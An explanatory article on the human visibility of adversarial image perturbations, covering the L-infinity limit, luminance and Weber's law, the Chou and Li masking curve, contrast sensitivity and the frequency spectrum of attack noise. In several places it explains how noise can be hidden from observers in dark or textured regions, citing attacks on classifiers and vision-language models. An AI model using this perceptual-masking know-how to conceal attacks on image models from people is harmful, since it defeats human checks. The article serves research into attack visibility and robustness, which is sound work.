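# Why adversarial image noise is visible on flat sky and hidden in texture: contrast sensitivity, luminance masking and texture masking

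## What does it mean for an adversarial perturbation to be visible?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it but doesn't change what a person recognizes in it. For example, an attacker can slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a truck so that a network that had classified it correctly now labels it a horse. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 paper opened the field, described such images as "visually hard to distinguish" from the originals. Attackers still aim for this, because people can act on a change they notice. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on what the picture shows.

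*The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) reprints a demonstration that Marcus Nadenau and colleagues published in 2000. A photograph of sky and rocks appears twice, with the same amount of noise in each copy. The noise is easy to notice in the copy where it lies on the sky, and much harder to find where it lies on the rocks. *GreedyFool* (2020) has a cruder version, in which blocks of three by three pixels each change by 100. People easily detect the blocks in a smooth region but struggle to recognise them in a textured one.

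### One limit for every pixel

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each of these code values runs from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, therefore holds 150,528 code values. Write δ for the whole list of changes that an attacker makes to them. The L-infinity norm of δ is the size of the largest single change,

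‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

and the usual rule of the game is that ‖δ‖∞ must not exceed a limit, ε (epsilon). Networks commonly read code values on a scale from 0 to 1, which is why ε comes as a fraction. An ε of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every code value move up or down by as much as 8 steps. Other norms keep different accounts: L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

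A perturbation that changes one code value by 8 has the same L-infinity norm as one that changes all 150,528 by 8. The norm doesn't depend on location either, so the limit is the same for the sky as for the rocks. Attacks do reach this limit. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks models that take in both pictures and text, the largest change was exactly 8/255 in every test condition. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) argues that a uniform limit suits human vision poorly, because people notice changes more on flat areas than on textured ones. L2 has a similar problem. When people judged adversarial images for *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), their judgements agreed better with distances computed by an untrained neural network than with L2 distances.

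Published papers disagree widely about how large ε can be before people see the change. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) treats 16/255 as imperceptible, based on a majority vote of six election security experts who looked at physical examples. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, declines to call even 8/255 imperceptible, because an L-infinity limit alone does not indicate how much a perturbation distorts an image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* describes 8/255 as small and perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images, and does not claim that it is invisible. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in the images and attacks, but much of it comes from loose use of the word "visible".

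### From code values to light

A code value is an instruction to a screen, and the eye responds to the luminance that the screen produces. Luminance is the light that a patch of screen emits, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength, and is measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Each screen converts code values to luminance along its own curve, so any calculation about visibility has to assume a particular screen.

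The reference display for all worked numbers is the monitor on which Chandler, Gaubatz and Hemami (2009), in *A Patch-Based Structural Masking Model with an Application to Compression*, measured how well pieces of photographs hide distortion. For a grey patch with code value X, they approximate its luminance as

L(X) = (0.7 + 0.026 X)^2.3

Their observers sat in a darkened room, about 82 centimetres from the screen. At that distance, one degree of the visual field covers 36.8 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide spans about six degrees. The luminance formula is a fit that is close at white, where it gives 98 cd/m² against a measured 99, but loose at black, where it gives 0.44 against a measured 1.2. A brighter screen or a closer seat would change the numbers calculated from these viewing conditions.

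Mid-grey, code value 128, has a luminance of 24.6 cd/m² on the display. Raising the code value by eight gives 27.7 cd/m², and lowering it by eight gives 21.8. The curve relating luminance to code value steepens towards white, so an increase of eight adds 4.9 cd/m² to a patch at code value 200, compared with 3.0 at mid-grey.

Absolute differences like these are a poor guide to visibility, because the eye responds mainly to differences relative to the surroundings. Contrast measures this relative difference and has several definitions. The usual one for a single spot on a plain background is Weber contrast, the difference in luminance divided by the luminance of the background. A mid-grey pixel raised by 8 has a Weber contrast of 3.0/24.6, or 12%. Noise has no single spot to measure, so Chandler and colleagues use RMS contrast, the standard deviation of the pattern's luminance divided by the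 mean luminance of the background. If noise raises half the pixels of a mid-grey patch by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, the most that ε = 8/255 allows, its luminance has a standard deviation of 2.9 cd/m² and its RMS contrast is about 0.12.

They calculate the numerator as though the noise were alone on a flat patch with the photograph's average code value. The same noise therefore has nearly the same RMS contrast on sky and gravel patches with the same average, even though people see it on the sky and miss it on the gravel. RMS contrast describes only the noise, so people have to look at the image to establish when the noise becomes visible.

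### A threshold is a point on a curve

A person shown the same faint noise twenty times will sometimes see it and sometimes miss it. The chance of detecting a pattern rises gradually with its amplitude, following an S-shaped psychometric curve, so no single amplitude separates hidden from visible. Researchers therefore use an agreed point on that curve as the detection threshold. UT Austin News' *New Research Could Help Humans See What Nature Hides*, which reports a 2017 study of patterns on natural backgrounds, gives an everyday version called the "just noticeable difference", the smallest difference that a person can detect the majority of the time.

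Asking "do you see it?" is a poor way to trace the curve, since people differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes. The standard remedy is forced choice. Chandler and colleagues put two patches side by side, one clean and one with added distortion, and the observer had seven seconds to pick the distorted one, sure or not. Right answers made the distortion fainter and wrong answers made it stronger, so that over 48 trials the procedure homed in on the observer's limit. They then fitted a Weibull function to the answers. For a choice between two, its standard form is

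P(c) = 1 − ½ · exp(−(c/α)^β)

where P is the chance of a right answer, c is the contrast of the distortion, α sets where the curve rises and β sets how steeply. At zero contrast the formula gives ½, which is pure guessing. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches 0.75. That figure is less arbitrary than it looks. An observer who truly sees the distortion on half the trials, and guesses on the rest, gets half of them right by sight and another quarter by luck. It follows that noise exactly at threshold is noise that people see about half the time, and noise somewhat below threshold still gets caught now and then.

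A staircase of this kind takes fewer trials. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) instead measured the curve at 20 fixed levels of distortion, with 15 repeats and 5 observers, and needed 1,500 forced choices to find one threshold, again at 75% correct.

Adversarial noise produces the same sort of curve. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbs personal photographs to stop image generators from learning from them. In its user study, 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and said which one was perturbed, each judging 30 pairs at each perturbation level. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale puts the 75% point near 11/255.

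The volunteers could also answer that both images were the same, so the paper treats 35% as chance level for three options. But one image in every pair was perturbed, so "the same" was never right. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so every time would have scored zero, so the 35% may well include some real detection. In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk similarly allowed "don't know" as an answer when they measured how much noise people can detect on photographs. They did this to shorten the sessions, and conceded that it works against the idea of forced choice.

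### Side by side, alone, or at a glance

In all these experiments, the clean image sits next to the altered one. This makes the task about as easy as it can be, because observers can compare the two spot by spot. They must rely more on memory when they see the images in succession. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), subjects saw two images one after the other and reported whether they were completely identical. Every tenth trial paired two plainly different pictures to check that subjects were paying attention.

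Outside the laboratory, people usually see a single image with no original to compare it with. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested detection under this condition by asking participants to sort 50 images, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at an ε of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The paper concludes that 58% of the perturbed images pass a human check even at the higher level. That is a fair description of what happened but a misleading measure of what people can see, because the participants were very cautious about calling an image perturbed. They wrongly flagged 2% of clean images at 16/255 and 6.9% at 8/255.

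Signal detection theory separates caution from sensitivity. It combines the two rates into one number,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell the images apart at all. The rates above give a d′ of about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. On the theory's usual assumptions, an observer with those values would score roughly 90% and 73% in a forced choice between two images. These are rough conversions from group averages. Still, they suggest that noise which people flagged barely a quarter of the time was sitting almost exactly at the conventional threshold.

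Other people given the single-image task did far better. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds were perturbed. A majority of answers were right from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% were right at 8/255. The design helped participants by first showing them examples of clean and perturbed images. Each bird also appeared in five versions, one clean and four with increasing noise, so participants could compare an image with the versions they remembered. And since four in five images were perturbed, a tendency to answer "perturbed" raised accuracy. The kind of attack also matters. In a second experiment for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants had to pick the more perturbed half of a set of images from four attacks,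 all at 16/255. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and 30% of those from another.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) try to test visibility in a way that is closer to how people see images in everyday life. Their framework is for attacks that ignore pixel limits, for example by recolouring a wall, but their definition of imperceptibility would also work for noise. Participants rate how modified an image seems on a graded scale, and the instructions avoid hinting at what to look for. An altered image counts as imperceptible if its expected rating is within a set tolerance, 0.2 in their own study, of the expected rating for untouched images. The comparison is with untouched images of the same kind, including their blemishes, so an altered image can differ plainly from its own original and still pass.

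An ε that hides a perturbation from someone glancing at a feed may leave it obvious to someone with the original open in another window. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports an experiment in which 38 people saw an image about 14 degrees wide for 63 milliseconds, then pressed a button to say which of two things it showed, such as a cat or a dog. Because they were not asked about noise, the task measured whether the perturbation affected their answers and did not yield a detection threshold. Noise that anyone would find in a side-by-side comparison could easily have gone unmentioned.

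### What moves the threshold

The brightness of the background, the fineness of the noise and the pattern of the background all affect the threshold, however people look at the image. Over most of a screen's range, people detect a change only when it reaches a roughly constant fraction of the background luminance, which is Weber's law. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness and cannot see very fine ones, which the contrast sensitivity function describes. A busy background raises the threshold for anything on top of it. This effect, called contrast masking, accounts for most of the difference between the rocks and the sky.

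Winkler and Süsstrunk found that a plain grey image always had the lowest noise threshold of their test pictures. Their observers also reported looking for the spots where the noise was easiest to detect. This makes a perturbation with a uniform ε hard to hide, because even if nine-tenths of a photograph is gravel, people will still find the noise if the remaining tenth is sky.

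## How does the brightness of the background change what can be seen?

Weber's law applies to other senses as well as to sight. RIT's *Weber's Law* illustrates it with weights: someone holding 2 kilograms notices an extra 0.2, and someone holding 5 kilograms needs an extra 0.5. The just noticeable difference is a tenth of the starting weight in both cases. For light, Weber's law is

ΔL / L = k

where L is the luminance of the background, ΔL is the smallest increase that an observer detects, and k is a constant. If the background becomes twice as bright, the increase has to be twice as large. The 2017 study that UT Austin News reported found the same straight-line rise on patches of natural scenes.

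The value of k depends on what people are looking for. Ramponi (2021), in *JNDs, adaptation, and ambient illumination*, notes that published values range from 0.01 for a steady striped pattern to 0.1 for a flashing square. Weber's law is therefore more useful for comparing backgrounds than for predicting a threshold from scratch.

### Where Weber's law breaks down

The law fails in dim light, partly because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a patch of the eye catches 10,000 photons on average, the count varies by about 100 from one moment to the next, or 1%. If it catches only 100, the count varies by about 10, which is 10%. An observer can't reliably detect an increase smaller than this variation, so the threshold follows the square root of the luminance:

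ΔL ∝ √L

Under the de Vries-Rose law, which applies in dim light, the smallest detectable increase in luminance is proportional to the square root of the background luminance. If the background is ten times darker, that increase is about three times smaller in absolute terms but about three times larger as a fraction of the background. In still dimmer light, noise that arises in the eye itself sets the limit, and the smallest detectable increase stays the same in absolute terms whatever the background.

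Textbooks often draw these as three straight segments with corners between them. Kaspiris-Rousellis, Fernandez-Alonso and Read (2020), in *Extending the Human Foveal Spatial Contrast Sensitivity Function to High Luminance Range*, tested that picture against more than a dozen published sets of measurements with striped patterns. The strict laws held only over limited ranges, with a gradual transition between them. Their model describes the whole course with one formula,

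S = S_max / √(1 + I_c/I + (I_d/I)²)

where S is sensitivity (one divided by threshold contrast), S_max is its ceiling, and I is the light reaching the retina, which depends on the luminance and the size of the pupil. When I is large, both fractions vanish and S is constant, as in Weber's law. As the light dims, I_c/I takes over and gives the square-root law, and then (I_d/I)² takes over and makes sensitivity proportional to light.

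I_c, the light level at which Weber's law begins to hold, is higher for finer patterns. Kaspiris-Rousellis and colleagues found that, on average, it grows with the 1.7th power of spatial frequency, so a pattern four times as fine needs about ten times as much light. Above roughly 16 cycles per degree, only one of the studies had good evidence of a Weber region. The finest pattern the reference display can show, alternating light and dark columns of pixels, has 18.4 cycles per degree. Noise that changes from pixel to pixel therefore contains components for which Weber's law may never hold on an ordinary screen.

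### Eight levels on a dark, a grey and a bright patch

On the reference display, a flat patch with code value 30 has a luminance of (0.7 + 0.026 × 30)^2.3 = 1.48^2.3, or 2.46 cd/m². Raising the code value by 8, to 38, gives 1.688^2.3, or 3.33 cd/m². The increase is 0.87 cd/m², about 35% of the background luminance.

The same step adds 12% at mid-grey (code value 128) and only 8% at code value 220, where it takes the luminance from 72.0 to 77.5 cd/m². The percentage falls because the background brightens faster than the increase grows. For small steps, a change of ΔX code values at code value X produces a relative change of

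ΔL / L ≈ 0.06 ΔX / (0.7 + 0.026 X)

and the denominator is smallest at black.

So an ε of 8/255 allows 2.9 times as much contrast on the dark patch as on the mid-grey one. If Weber's law held even at the lowest luminances, adversarial noise would be most visible in shadows. An attacker who wanted the noise to be equally visible everywhere could then change pixels at code value 30 by only about one level for every three at mid-grey.

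### The curve from image coding

Engineers who compress images have long used a rule that allows far more in the shadows. It comes from Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*. Their aim was to discard the parts of an image that people wouldn't miss, which requires an estimate of how much distortion each area can hide. Wu (2019), in a survey of such estimates, calls theirs a pioneering model. For a background with average code value B, its luminance part sets the threshold, in code values, at

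17 × (1 − √(B/127)) + 3, for B up to 127

3 × (B − 127)/128 + 3, for B above 127

The threshold is 20 levels at pure black. At code value 30, the square root is 0.486, so the threshold is 17 × (1 − 0.486) + 3, or 11.7 levels. It falls to 3.0 at code value 128 and rises again to 5.2 at code value 220. The table compares these thresholds with those from Weber's law on the reference display, with k chosen so that the two agree at mid-grey.

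| | Code value 30 | Code value 128 | Code value 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance of the patch (cd/m²) | 2.46 | 24.6 | 72.0 |
| Increase from a step of 8 levels | 35% | 12% | 8% |
| Threshold under Weber's law (levels) | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Threshold on the Chou and Li curve (levels) | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Chou and Li threshold as a share of luminance | 54% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

The two rules nearly coincide above mid-grey because the upper branch of the curve simplifies to 3(B + 1)/128, or about 2.3% of the code value, which is Weber's law applied to code values. Luminance is roughly a power of the code value at the bright end, so changing the code value by a constant fraction also changes luminance by a nearly constant fraction.

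At code value 30, which is below mid-grey, they differ by a factor of ten. The square root in the lower branch makes the threshold fall as the background brightens, the opposite of its effect in the de Vries-Rose law. Under that law, the threshold is nearly constant in code values, because the display's exponent of 2.3 almost cancels the square root. If the threshold is 3 levels at mid-grey, the law predicts 3.4 levels at code value 30.

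On the Chou and Li curve, the usual ε of 8 levels is below threshold on flat areas darker than about code value 63 and above it on lighter ones. But under Weber's law, the same change at code value 30 is nearly eight times the threshold.

### What could hide noise in the dark?

A fixed step in code value produces 2.9 times as much contrast at code value 30 as at mid-grey. Dark areas therefore hide noise better only if the threshold contrast there is more than 2.9 times the threshold at mid-grey. The Chou and Li curve implies that it is about twelve times as high.

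Some of that rise comes from the eye's own loss of sensitivity in dim light. Sund (2022), in *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges*, measured this loss under conditions fairly close to those of a photograph on a screen. Ten observers looked for faint bars in a plain area about nine degrees wide, surrounded by a patchwork of random greys. The display followed a medical standard that spaces grey levels by just noticeable differences, so thresholds in those units should be equal at every brightness. For bars of 4 cycles per degree, the thresholds were nearly equal, at about half a unit on dark, mid-grey and bright areas.

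The measurements thus support the standard, which implies only a modest loss. In Sund's figures, one unit is about 0.9% of the luminance at 31 cd/m² and roughly 1.7% between 2 and 4 cd/m². Threshold contrast for these coarse bars therefore roughly doubles from mid-grey to code value 30 on the reference display. This raises the threshold at code value 30 from one level to two, which is still below the three levels at mid-grey.

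Fine patterns behave differently. For bars one pixel wide, about 16 cycles per degree, thresholds were almost ten times higher throughout. On the dimmest of the three display settings (1 to 250 cd/m²), they were also significantly higher on the dark area than on the mid-grey or bright ones. This increase exceeds the loss that the standard already allows for, and agrees with Kaspiris-Rousellis and colleagues' finding that fine patterns need more light. Much adversarial noise is fine-grained, so darkness should hide it more than it hides coarse distortion.

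Room light falling on the screen can have a larger effect. It adds the same luminance to every patch, which hardly matters on a bright area but can exceed a dark area's own luminance. Suppose that the reference display reflects 4 cd/m², the upper end of one estimate that Ramponi cites for a moderately lit room. A step of 8 levels then raises the luminance by 13% at code value 30, down from 35%, and by 11% at mid-grey. The two percentages become equal at about 6.5 cd/m² of reflected light. Above that, Weber's law itself predicts that dark areas hide noise better than mid-grey ones.

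How bright the room must be for a screen to reflect 6.5 cd/m² depends on the screen. Sund assumed that a screen reflects 0.005 cd/m² per lux (the unit of light falling on a surface), so reflecting that much would take 1,300 lux. An example from Ramponi uses a coefficient four times as high, which lowers the figure to 325 lux, about the level of an ordinary office. The first screens used for medical images were dim and highly reflective. If the screens of 1995 were similar, the curve may well describe them better than a modern anti-reflective panel.

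Even so, reflected light can't account for the full height of the curve on the reference display, which is 11.7 levels. With 20 cd/m² of reflected light, Weber's law predicts a threshold of about 5 levels at code value 30. More reflected light would raise the prediction, but only toward a limit of 10 levels.

The screen's black level, the light it emits when showing black, also matters. On the reference display it is about 0.8 cd/m² higher than the formula gives, but adding that difference to every patch lowers the 35% figure only to 27%. On a screen with a much deeper black, the same white and a plain power curve with an exponent of 2.3, a patch at code value 30 emits only 0.7 cd/m², so stray light overwhelms it more easily. Weber's law then predicts a threshold below one level in a dark room, but almost 9 levels with 20 cd/m² of reflected light. With that much reflected light, the old curve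 and Weber's law are fairly close.

Stray light also arises inside the eye, where the cornea, lens and retina scatter some light from bright parts of the image onto dark ones. In *A Model of Local Adaptation*, Vangorp, Myszkowski and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of this glare using a custom display that could exceed 5,000 cd/m². Observers adapted to a uniform field and then had 200 milliseconds to judge whether a faint edge on a tiny patch was horizontal or vertical. Thresholds were higher when a dark patch lay on a bright field, as a standard model of glare predicted.

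Two studies of how dark a screen needs to be suggest that dim light is harder to see in bright surroundings. In the one described in Display Daily's *black level visibility study*, 25 observers looked for a small pattern on a screen in front of an evenly lit white wall. They needed a brighter pattern as the wall grew brighter, even though the screen reflected none of the light sources. In *The luminance of pure black*, Mantiuk likewise expects the lowest luminance that people can tell from black to be much higher in brighter scenes. Glare needs something bright nearby, so it can help to hide noise in the shadow under a sunlit rock but not in a photograph that is dark all over.

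The remaining candidate is adaptation to the whole screen. If the eye sets its sensitivity by the average brightness of a picture, it will be poorly adjusted to the dark parts. Ramponi gives a formula for this case,

c = (c₀/4) × (L + S)² / (L × S)

where c is the threshold contrast on a patch of luminance L, S is the luminance to which the eye has adapted, and c₀ is the threshold contrast when the two are equal. With the eye adapted to mid-grey, a patch at code value 30 is ten times darker than S, and the formula gives 121/40, so the threshold contrast is 3.0 times its best value. That just exceeds the 2.9 needed for dark areas to hide noise better. In code values, the threshold is 3.3 levels, far below the curve's 11.7.

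It is doubtful that the eye adapts this broadly. Ramponi assumes that the light over the whole fovea, the central five degrees or so of vision, sets S. On the reference display, that would cover most of a 224-pixel image. But when Vangorp and colleagues varied the size of a bright disk around a faint edge, the threshold levelled off once the disk was about half a degree wide, which is 18 pixels on the reference display. Rings of light six or more degrees across had a negligible effect. A person who looks steadily at a dark area wider than half a degree should therefore adapt to it and see it about as well as its low luminance allows. Someone whose gaze jumps around the picture may not have time to adapt, and the model of Vangorp and colleagues covers only the steady state.

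The data therefore support both a real loss of sensitivity in dim light, especially to fine patterns, and an effect of stray light from the room and within the eye. Adaptation to the whole screen has much less support. Shadows can hide more code-value noise than mid-grey areas, but this depends on the room and the screen. An allowance of 12 levels at code value 30 looks too generous for a good monitor in a dark room.

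All these experiments used bars, edges or other simple patterns. *Masking of Gaussian Noise in Color Images* (Calvo, Latorre-Carmona and colleagues, 2025) tested random noise, which is closer to adversarial noise. People judged which of two synthetic colour patches was noisier, at four luminance levels and four starting amounts of noise, giving more than 10,000 judgements. When the starting noise was weak, brighter patches hid it better, as expected from Weber's law in code values. When it was stronger, people noticed it most easily at middle luminances, which resembles the dip in the Chou and Li curve. But because the patches were already noisy, the results show how well people compare amounts of noise, not how much noise must be present before they first notice it.

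### The curve is not Weber's law

Papers on adversarial attacks often cite Weber's law as the basis for this curve. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses the curve to limit the change to each pixel and describes it as calculated from Weber's law. *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) also cites the law for the luminance part of its model. Weber's law roughly matches the upper half of the curve but gives the wrong direction for the lower half. An attacker following Weber's law would reduce the noise in shadows, where the curve allows the most.

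*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* gives a sounder reason for its luminance term, which is that the eye is less sensitive on dark backgrounds. *GreedyFool* lists the curve and Weber's law as separate factors, then combines them by dividing each change by the curve's threshold instead of the background intensity used in Weber's law.

The formula printed by Wang and colleagues also leaves out the "+ 3" from the lower branch. Without it, the threshold at code value 30 is 8.7 levels instead of 11.7, and it falls to zero at code value 127 before jumping to 3 at 128. A flat mid-grey wall could then receive no noise on some pixels and three levels on their neighbours, although no one could see the difference between the two greys.

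## How do the fineness and colour of the noise change what can be seen?

In Sund's experiment, people needed almost ten times as much contrast to see bars one pixel wide as to see bars four times as wide. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) gives people's sensitivity at every fineness they can see. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold contrast, so a sensitivity of 200 means a threshold contrast of 0.5%.

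Researchers measure the contrast sensitivity function with gratings, which are stripes whose luminance varies as a sine wave. A grating's contrast is the height of the wave above its mean, divided by the mean. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, put a small grating in one quarter of a screen and asked observers which quarter it was in. Observers could look for as long as they liked, and each threshold took 25 to 35 trials. The main experiment covered gratings from 0.5 to 6 cycles per degree.

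Wuerger and colleagues found that, on backgrounds of 2 cd/m² or more, sensitivity to black-and-white gratings was highest at 1 to 2 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Triantaphillidou, Jarvis and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast sensitivity in images of natural scenes*, put the usual peak at about 4 cycles per degree. Part of the difference arises because Wuerger and colleagues made the patch smaller as the stripes became finer, so that it always showed about two cycles, and smaller patches are harder to see.

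Contrast sensitivity falls for fine stripes largely because the eye's optics blur them into an even grey before the light reaches the retina. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) note in *castleCSF* that blur alone can explain the fall when people look straight at a patch with a fixed number of stripes.

One explanation for the fall in contrast sensitivity at the coarse end is lateral inhibition, in which light on one part of the retina weakens the response of neighbouring cells. A very broad stripe lights a cell and its neighbours equally, so much of the response cancels. Triantaphillidou and colleagues note that not all researchers accept this explanation. The fall fades when a pattern flickers, but noise in a photograph doesn't flicker.

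### A formula for the curve

castleCSF is a single model of contrast sensitivity that Ashraf and colleagues fitted to measurements from 18 studies. It takes in the fineness, size, colour and flicker of a pattern, the background's luminance and colour, and the pattern's distance from the centre of gaze. Its typical error is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5 in sensitivity, which is roughly how much observers differ from one another. A neural network trained on the same data had an error of 5.8 decibels and predicted implausible trends.

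The small error slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the fit can shift all the sensitivities from one study up or down together, which hides some of the disagreement between laboratories about absolute levels. The model also does not account for a pattern's orientation, and it assumes a plain background, although a patterned one raises the thresholds.

For a motionless grey pattern in the centre of gaze, on a mid-grey background of 24.6 cd/m², the published equations reduce to

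S(f) = 54.3 × f × √A × 10^(−(log₁₀(f / 1.2))²)

1/A = 1/a + (1 + (f / 0.70)²) / 157

where S is sensitivity, f is the fineness in cycles per degree and a is the area of the pattern in square degrees. A is the area over which the eye can pool what it sees. It shrinks for finer patterns, so enlarging a patch of fine stripes soon stops helping. The last factor in the first equation is a hump centred on 1.2 cycles per degree, and the model never lets it drop below 0.90 on the coarse side.

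Converting pixels to cycles per degree takes one division. One cycle needs a light stripe and a dark stripe, so stripes w pixels wide on the reference display have a fineness of

f = 36.8 / (2w) = 18.4 / w

The table applies both formulas to stripes that fill a 224-pixel image, which covers about 37 square degrees.

| Stripe width (pixels) | Cycles per degree | Sensitivity | Threshold contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
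| 37 | 0.5 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 9.2 | 2 | 332 | 0.3% |
| 4.6 | 4 | 236 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 18.4 | 19 | 5.4% |

The most visible stripes are therefore roughly five to nine pixels wide. The threshold calculated from the formula is about nine times higher at 16 cycles per degree than at 4, close to what Sund measured.

Darkness lowers the whole contrast sensitivity curve and moves its peak towards coarser patterns. At code value 30, the model predicts a threshold contrast 2.3 times its mid-grey value for stripes of 4 cycles per degree, but 4.8 times for stripes one pixel wide. The threshold contrast must rise nearly threefold for a dark area to hide more code-value noise than a mid-grey one. Even in a dark room, shadows should therefore hide pixel-fine noise better than mid-grey areas do, but not coarse noise.

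### The same eight levels, fine and coarse

Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard to a mid-grey image, raising half the pixels by 8 and lowering the other half by 8. Whether the squares are one pixel wide or eight, the noise has the same L-infinity norm, 8/255, and the same RMS contrast, about 0.12.

The strongest stripes in a checkerboard are diagonal and lie closer together than its rows and columns by a factor of √2. A checkerboard of single pixels therefore has a fineness of 26 cycles per degree, above the display's limit of 18.4 along a row or column. With eight-pixel squares, the fineness is 3.3 cycles per degree. Each of the two sets of diagonal stripes has a contrast of 9.6%, which is 81% of the checkerboard's contrast.

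According to the formula, the threshold contrast is 12.9% for the fine diagonal stripes and 0.36% for the coarse ones. The single-pixel checkerboard has three-quarters of its threshold contrast, so people would usually miss it. The blotchy checkerboard has 27 times its threshold contrast and would still be visible if its squares differed from the background by only one code value.

Measurements with noise support these figures. Watson, Yang and colleagues (1996), in *Visual Thresholds for Wavelet Quantization Error*, added random patterns to a mid-grey screen whose response curve had the same exponent as the reference display, 2.3. Each pattern contained only a narrow range of fineness and one orientation. Their thresholds, in code values, fit

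T = 0.495 × 10^(0.466 × (log₁₀(f / 0.401g))²)

where T is the peak amplitude of the pattern and f is the finest horizontal or vertical repeat in its range. The factor g is 1 for horizontal and vertical patterns and 0.534 for diagonal ones, which are harder to see.

Random noise rarely reaches its peak, whereas a checkerboard is at its peak in every pixel, so a fair comparison uses standard deviations. After an approximate conversion, the thresholds for diagonal noise are 11 levels in the finest range and 0.4 in the range that includes the eight-pixel squares. castleCSF predicts 10.7 and 0.3 levels for the two checkerboards. The results are surprisingly close, given that castleCSF models gratings, while the experiment used brief flashes of noise and had brightness data from only two people.

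Watson and colleagues also enlarged their patterns two and four times. When they expressed fineness in cycles per degree, the thresholds hardly depended on pixel size. An attacker can choose the pixel values but can't control how large each pixel appears to the viewer. A viewer who enlarges an image eight times turns the checkerboard of single pixels into the blotchy one without changing ε.

Single pixels on the reference display are large enough to see. In *Resolution Limit of the Eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) moved a screen towards and away from 18 observers to find the finest high-contrast pattern they could detect. For black-and-white patterns, the limit was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree. The reference display has only 36.8 pixels per degree, so single-pixel noise on it goes unnoticed only when its contrast is low.

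### The spectrum of adversarial noise

Real perturbations are mixtures of many finenesses. A Fourier transform separates them into waves, and the energy at each fineness forms the spectrum. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reflects an early belief about this spectrum, calling it natural to suppose that perturbations mainly change an image's fine detail, since people rarely notice them.

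Measurements show that adversarial noise is not always fine-grained. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates whether raising or lowering each code value would increase the network's error, then changes every value by ε in that direction. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that the energy of such single-step perturbations is concentrated at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, which differed between networks and image collections and weren't always high.

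Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the direction each time. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the perturbations from one such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). Against a normally trained network, their energy was spread evenly over all frequencies. The perturbations look like fine noise next to a photograph, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Against a network trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies.

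*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that perturbations follow the frequency sensitivity of the network under attack. This sensitivity peaks at medium and high frequencies in standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but is concentrated at low frequencies in adversarially trained ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

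The fineness of the noise also depends on how the attack builds it. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), attacks that adjusted pixels directly kept much of their energy at high frequencies, while an attack that worked through the compressed code of an image generator produced mostly coarse changes.

Noise with an even spectrum is useful for working out which part of the noise people see. Suppose every pixel of a mid-grey image moves up or down by 8 levels at random, with its three colour channels moving together. Three-quarters of the energy then lies in the finest range that Watson and colleagues tested. The table compares the noise in each range with their thresholds for horizontal or vertical patterns. All figures are approximate standard deviations in code values.

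| Fineness (cycles per degree) | 9.2 to 18.4 | 4.6 to 9.2 | 2.3 to 4.6 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of ±8 levels | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for brightness | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Threshold for red-green | 11 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Threshold for yellow-purple | 15 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The finest range contains most of the noise's energy, but the noise there is only about at its brightness threshold. In the three coarser ranges, it is 1.6 to 1.8 times the threshold. People looking at pixel noise on a plain surface therefore mostly detect the faint clumps that form when neighbouring pixels happen to get lighter or darker together.

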